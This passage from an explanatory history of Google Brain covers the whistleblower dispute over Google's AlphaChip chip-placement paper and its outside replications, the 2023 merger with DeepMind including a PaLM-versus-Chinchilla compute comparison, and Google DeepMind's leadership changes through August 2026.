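Chatterjee says that he then told Google he would take the matter to Pichai and Alphabet's board, and that Yagnik asked for permission to fire him. Google dismissed him in March 2022. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported that Google would not say why. Goldie accused Chatterjee of harassing her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them, which his lawyer denied. By then, someone had anonymously posted the rejected draft online. Two Google workers confirmed that it was genuine, and Chatterjee says he was not the source.

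Ghahramani defended the *Nature* paper on Twitter on 7 April, writing that others had "independently replicated" the work and that Google had "open-sourced" it. This is one of the few decisions in the affair, or in Brain's other disputes of the period, directly documented as his. Both statements were partly right. Another team inside Google did the replication, and Google had published code in January 2022. But the chip blocks behind the paper's main results were proprietary, and there were some important parts of the program that outsiders could run but not read.

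### The lawsuit

Chatterjee sued Google in May 2022 under California's whistleblower protection law. He alleges that the paper's claims could mislead shareholders and a chip software company that was discussing a $120 million cloud computing deal with Google. Google called the matter a disagreement between scientists. According to a court document that Goldie and colleagues quote, Chatterjee told a Google investigator that he suspected fraud but had no evidence. He denies saying this.

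In July 2023 a judge tentatively ruled that Chatterjee's whistleblower and wrongful termination claims could go ahead, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). Google had earlier won dismissal of other claims. The judge reasoned that a dispute could be an internal personnel matter and still involve a report of suspected lawbreaking. He was deciding only whether Chatterjee had a case to argue, not whether the paper was fraudulent. It is unclear whether or how the case has ended.

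### Does the chip method work?

Outside researchers soon began their own tests. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) first reported in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that simulated annealing and human experts did better than Google's method. Andrew Kahng had written an admiring commentary for *Nature* when Google's paper appeared. On 20 September 2023 the journal attached a warning to Google's paper and began an investigation, and the next day it retracted his commentary (Retraction Watch, *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023).

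*Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024. According to Goldie and colleagues, it found little to correct, and that September it removed the warning and published an addendum in support of the paper. Google renamed the method AlphaChip and released a version already trained on 20 blocks from its own chips.

Igor Markov, a chip researcher, wrote in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that errors of conduct, analysis and reporting had substantially undermined the paper's integrity. Goldie and colleagues replied that Markov had not disclosed that he was a co-author of "Stronger Baselines", or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They also criticised the outside tests by Kahng's group, saying it had not trained the system on other chips first, although learning from experience was the system's main advantage. They said the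 group had also used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, stopped training early and tested the system on older kinds of chip.

Cheng and colleagues answered most of these objections in a peer-reviewed revision in late 2025. They used Google's own pre-trained model, ten times as many of those processes as before, twice the recommended training and more modern designs. Simulated annealing still performed better. On an example block that Google had released, AlphaChip reached a cost of 0.761 after 55 hours with eight graphics processors, while simulated annealing reached 0.750 in 11 hours without any.

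That gap is small, but a better score did not reliably mean a better chip. Across 30 layouts, Cheng and colleagues found that the score was only weakly related to the final wiring length and hardly related to timing. In the full design of one public processor, a human expert's layout had 27% shorter wiring than AlphaChip's. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* results.

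Google's best evidence for the method is its own use of it. Goldie and colleagues list 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of TPU, and say that the chip maker MediaTek has extended the method for its own designs. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded their own company, and Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* credits them with using AI to design four generations of TPUs. Google's engineers would be unlikely to risk such expensive chips on bad layouts just to protect a paper. This shows that the method is useful, but doesn't establish that it beats the best alternatives.

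Google cites a blind internal study from May 2020 that compared its method with two commercial programs. In that study, Google's method beat one program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat the other on 15 and lost on 1. In his complaint, Chatterjee describes what appears to be the same study and says it was unfair. He says Google's team tuned its system for individual blocks but ran the commercial tools on default settings, and that more than a third of one tool's runs failed. Google says software licences prevent it from publishing such comparisons.

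The public evidence therefore supports the critics who dispute the paper's strongest claim, that its method was better than existing ones, but it does not establish fraud. Most of the people arguing have a stake in one of the competing methods or in the lawsuit. Patrick Madden, a chip design researcher at Binghamton University who wrote neither paper, told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the matter by running AlphaChip on the standard public benchmarks itself.

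## Why was Brain merged with DeepMind, and what became of it?

On 20 April 2023 Google announced that it was merging Brain and DeepMind into a new unit, Google DeepMind. Researchers from the two laboratories had already begun building a language model together to compete with OpenAI. Dean later said he had pressed for this in a memo, because Google was dividing its computing power and best people among too many projects.

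### Brain in early 2023

There is no reliable public figure for Brain's size at the time of the merger. In January 2023 Pichai announced about 12,000 job cuts across Alphabet, roughly 6% of its workforce, but it is unclear how many people Brain lost.

ChatGPT had alarmed Google, which declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared for its search business, according to Nolan (2026) in the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. On the day of the merger, Alba and Love (2023) reported in the Bloomberg story *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that the rush to release competing products had demoralised some workers. Workers said that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up. These complaints came from Google staff in general, so they are only indirect evidence of the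 mood in Brain.

The pressure continued after Bard's launch. Later in 2023, The Information reported that lawyers could review a new Bard feature in a day, and that preparing one, which might once have taken three months, now took a week. The pace startled some staff and invigorated others.

According to Alba and Love, people inside Google had typically seen DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in products. But in February 2023 Alphabet said it would move DeepMind from "Other Bets", its category for long-term ventures, to corporate costs, because other parts of the company were using its technology.

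### The Gemini project

According to a report in The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *Gemini*, both laboratories wanted to build a competitor to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Each plan would have needed enormous computing power, and one person familiar with the situation said the two had "little choice but to work together". The joint project had begun only weeks earlier, after Bard failed to keep up with ChatGPT, and was expected to use tens of thousands of Google's TPU chips. Employees at both laboratories agreed that OpenAI had outflanked them, and it had also hired away some of their important researchers.

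Relations between Brain and DeepMind had not always been good, and The Information used the word "grudges" in its headline. Dean took a technical role in the project and was writing code for it. The Decoder called him the head of Google Brain, although Ghahramani had been leading the team for at least nine months.

Oriol Vinyals, who had started at Brain before moving to DeepMind, became the project's technical co-lead with Dean. He said in a 2026 interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, that the project began in early 2023. The working title was "Titan", which Dean disliked. He suggested "Gemini", Latin for "twins", and told Google's blog that the twins were the Brain and DeepMind teams.

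### Dean's case against two laboratories

In February 2026, Dean described his memo on Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering. He said he had written one page arguing that Google was "being stupid" by fragmenting its resources. Brain was working on large language models, while other groups in Brain and Google Research were working on multimodal models, which handle images and other material as well as text. DeepMind had its own language model, Chinchilla, and its own multimodal model, Flamingo. Dean proposed a single team that would train one model, multimodal from the start, and he said this was the origin of Gemini. In the later interview, he remembered the memo as half a page long and suggested that Google publish it.

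The podcast's host had asked Dean about a criticism from David Luan, a vice president at OpenAI before he worked at Google. Luan thought Brain ran a kind of marketplace in which everyone had a quota of computing power, while OpenAI was willing to bet almost everything on one project. Dean said he would "somewhat agree".

Quotas suited a team whose researchers chose their own topics. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, needed a good idea and access to a model that somebody else had trained. But training that model took thousands of chips at once, far more than a researcher's ordinary quota. Koray Kavukcuoglu, then a research leader at DeepMind, made a related point in an interview with The Transcript Desk. He said that ten years earlier a team's organisation had mattered less than its freedom to explore, but that large models needed "a focused operation".

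Dean gave this account three years later, when Gemini had already succeeded. Some of the division he complained of was inside Google Research, which he ran, so he could presumably have combined Brain's language and multimodal projects himself, without involving DeepMind.

Having two laboratories also had advantages, since they could back different ideas. DeepMind, for example, had spent years working on predicting protein shapes. That work won a Nobel prize but, as Fortune (2025) noted, added little to Google's profits. By late 2025 the merged unit focused almost entirely on large general-purpose models.

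### PaLM and Chinchilla

Two models from 2022 give a rough idea of what the separation cost. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For each token, the model uses every weight in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The estimates for the two models are:

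| | PaLM (Google Research) | Chinchilla (DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 540 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 780 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per weight | 1.4 | 20 |
| Training operations | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

PaLM took more than four times as much computation as DeepMind's Chinchilla, but DeepMind's results implied that Google had used it inefficiently. DeepMind's researchers had trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that, as computation grows, developers should increase the number of weights and the amount of training text in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. Chinchilla, which was trained at about this ratio, beat an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many weights and used about the same computation.

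With 20 tokens per weight, the formula becomes 120 × weights². The computation used to train PaLM would then have been enough to train a model with about 145 billion weights, roughly a quarter of PaLM's size, on 2.9 trillion tokens, nearly four times as much text. By DeepMind's estimate, this smaller model would have predicted text better. It would also have cost about a quarter as much to run, an important saving for a company planning to offer a chatbot to millions of people.

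DeepMind posted its paper on 29 March 2022, six days before Google announced PaLM. By then it was too late to change PaLM's design, and it is unclear whether Brain's researchers had heard about the finding earlier. If they hadn't, the separation between the two labs kept Google from applying the finding to an expensive model.

Still, Google could have fixed that problem by getting the two teams to talk. In May 2023, three weeks after the merger, it announced PaLM 2. The largest version had fewer weights than PaLM but took more computation to train, and its developers reported that their own experiments supported increasing weights and training text in equal proportion. Brain must have done most of this work before the merger, so it had learned this while still a separate laboratory.

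The comparison is also weak evidence that Google needed to pool its chips, because adding Chinchilla's computation to PaLM's would have raised the total by only 23%. That 23% leaves out experiments, failed runs and other models such as Flamingo, so the real duplication was larger, but there are no public figures for it. Despite its inefficiency, PaLM did better than Chinchilla on average across 58 tasks on which Google compared them.

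### The announcement of 20 April 2023

Pichai and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, each wrote to staff about the merger. Their notes, published by Google and Google DeepMind (2023), set out who would do what:

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of DeepMind | Chief executive of Google DeepMind |
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google Research | Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai |
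| Zoubin Ghahramani | Head of Brain | Member of Google DeepMind's research leadership, reporting to Kavukcuoglu |
| Eli Collins | Vice president at Google | Vice president of product at Google DeepMind |
| James Manyika | Senior vice president, technology and society | Also head of Google Research |

A new scientific board, led by Kavukcuoglu, would oversee the unit's research. Dean and Ghahramani were to help choose the board's members, along with Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis and Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders.

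DeepMind's leaders therefore got most of the authority over staff. Ghahramani, who had run a whole laboratory, now worked under DeepMind's research chief. Collins, who had defended the chip researchers against Chatterjee in 2020, was the only person from Google's side who Hassabis said would join his team of direct deputies.

Pichai called Dean's new job an "elevated role". Two unnamed people told Alba and Love that he was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. These descriptions are compatible. As chief scientist to both Google DeepMind and Google Research, Dean would help set their direction and lead the most important technical projects, starting with Gemini. But he gave up the division he had run since 2018, and with it his authority over Brain's researchers. The change may have suited him, since he was already writing code for Gemini.

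### Speed and safety

Pichai and Hassabis both wrote that the merger would help Google build more capable AI "safely and responsibly". They also stressed speed. Hassabis wanted faster work and simpler decisions, and Pichai expected the combined team to "significantly accelerate" progress. Neither explained how the new unit would organise its safety research or who could delay a release.

Few reactions to the merger from people working on AI safety are on record. One early online comment pointed to acceleration as one of the merger's goals. Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked part-time at Brain since 2013, announced in May 2023 that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said Google had acted very responsibly, and he did not present his departure as a protest against the merger.

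The merger also separated much of Google's work on responsible AI from the people building its largest models. Croak's centre, which had taken over Brain's Ethical AI team in 2021, stayed in Google Research under Manyika. Google reversed this in April 2024, when Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other teams with related duties had recently joined Google's central trust and safety group, where the company was increasing its testing of AI systems.

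The same reorganisation completed the technical side of the merger by moving all the Google Research teams that built large models to Google DeepMind, which would become the single point of contact for product teams that wanted to use those models. Google Research kept its work on computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applications in science and society.

Pichai ended the note by warning staff that Google was a business, and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

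### Gemini and Kavukcuoglu's rise

Bard switched to PaLM 2 in the second quarter of 2023, according to IBM's *What is Google Gemini?*. The merged unit's first joint model, Gemini 1.0, came out that December in three sizes. Early in 2024 Google renamed Bard to Gemini. Around the same time, it had to suspend the chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people because the chatbot was producing historically inaccurate ones.

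Later versions did much better. In November 2025 Fortune reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the top of closely watched rankings of AI models. Nolan recalls that OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own soon afterwards. This success is the best evidence for the merger, though it can't show how well two separate laboratories would have done with the same money and chips.

Kavukcuoglu gained most from the new structure. He became Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, and in June 2025 Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect, a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* that his task was to get Gemini into Google's products faster and that he would move from London to Mountain View.

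### The overhaul of August 2026

By the summer of 2026 Google was behind again. Nolan, who spoke to three current and one former DeepMind employees, reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. Three engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding the year before. They also described burnout, and one reported working 60-hour weeks.

Prominent researchers were leaving. Noam Shazeer, who had returned from Character.AI in 2024 to help lead Gemini, went to OpenAI in June. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, left for Anthropic the same week.

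Google's military work caused a separate dispute. In April the company signed a deal that let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and London staff began a campaign for union recognition. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June and gave the deal as his reason. He had tried to enlist Dean as an ally. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several employees had publicly said they resigned over the deal.

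On 5 August Pichai announced that Hassabis would give up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu would take charge as senior vice president, responsible for Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. Hassabis wrote in his part of Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he wanted time to help shape what happens as AI approaches human-level generality, which he felt was "close at hand".

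Dean left the company the same day, after 27 years, to found a start-up with Sanjay Ghemawat, his longtime programming partner. Pichai's note mentioned only these two, but Constantin (2026), in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*, pointed out that the start-up's website listed four founders. The others were Vinyals and Quoc Le, one of Brain's first researchers. Shazeer had already left, so Gemini had lost all three of its technical leads in about two months.

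The new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate scientific experiments, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. It is a public benefit corporation, a business with a legal duty to consider a public purpose as well as profit. Although Google lost the people involved, the split was probably not bitter, since Google is a founding investor and will supply cloud computing.

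Some London staff feared that Google was absorbing their laboratory. Three engineers told Nolan that the loss of a chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu's base in California, continued a gradual shift of power to Mountain View. Google denied this and said that Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research freedom. The 2023 merger had put Brain's Californian researchers under managers from London, so if the engineers are right, power has since moved the other way.

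A few people have gone back to Google. Barret Zoph, a former Brain researcher who went on to OpenAI and then a start-up, agreed to return as a vice president of research, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*.

Ghahramani stayed at Google DeepMind. MIT Technology Review's speaker biography lists him as a vice president of research there. The August announcement did not mention him, and it is unclear whether he still reports directly to Kavukcuoglu.
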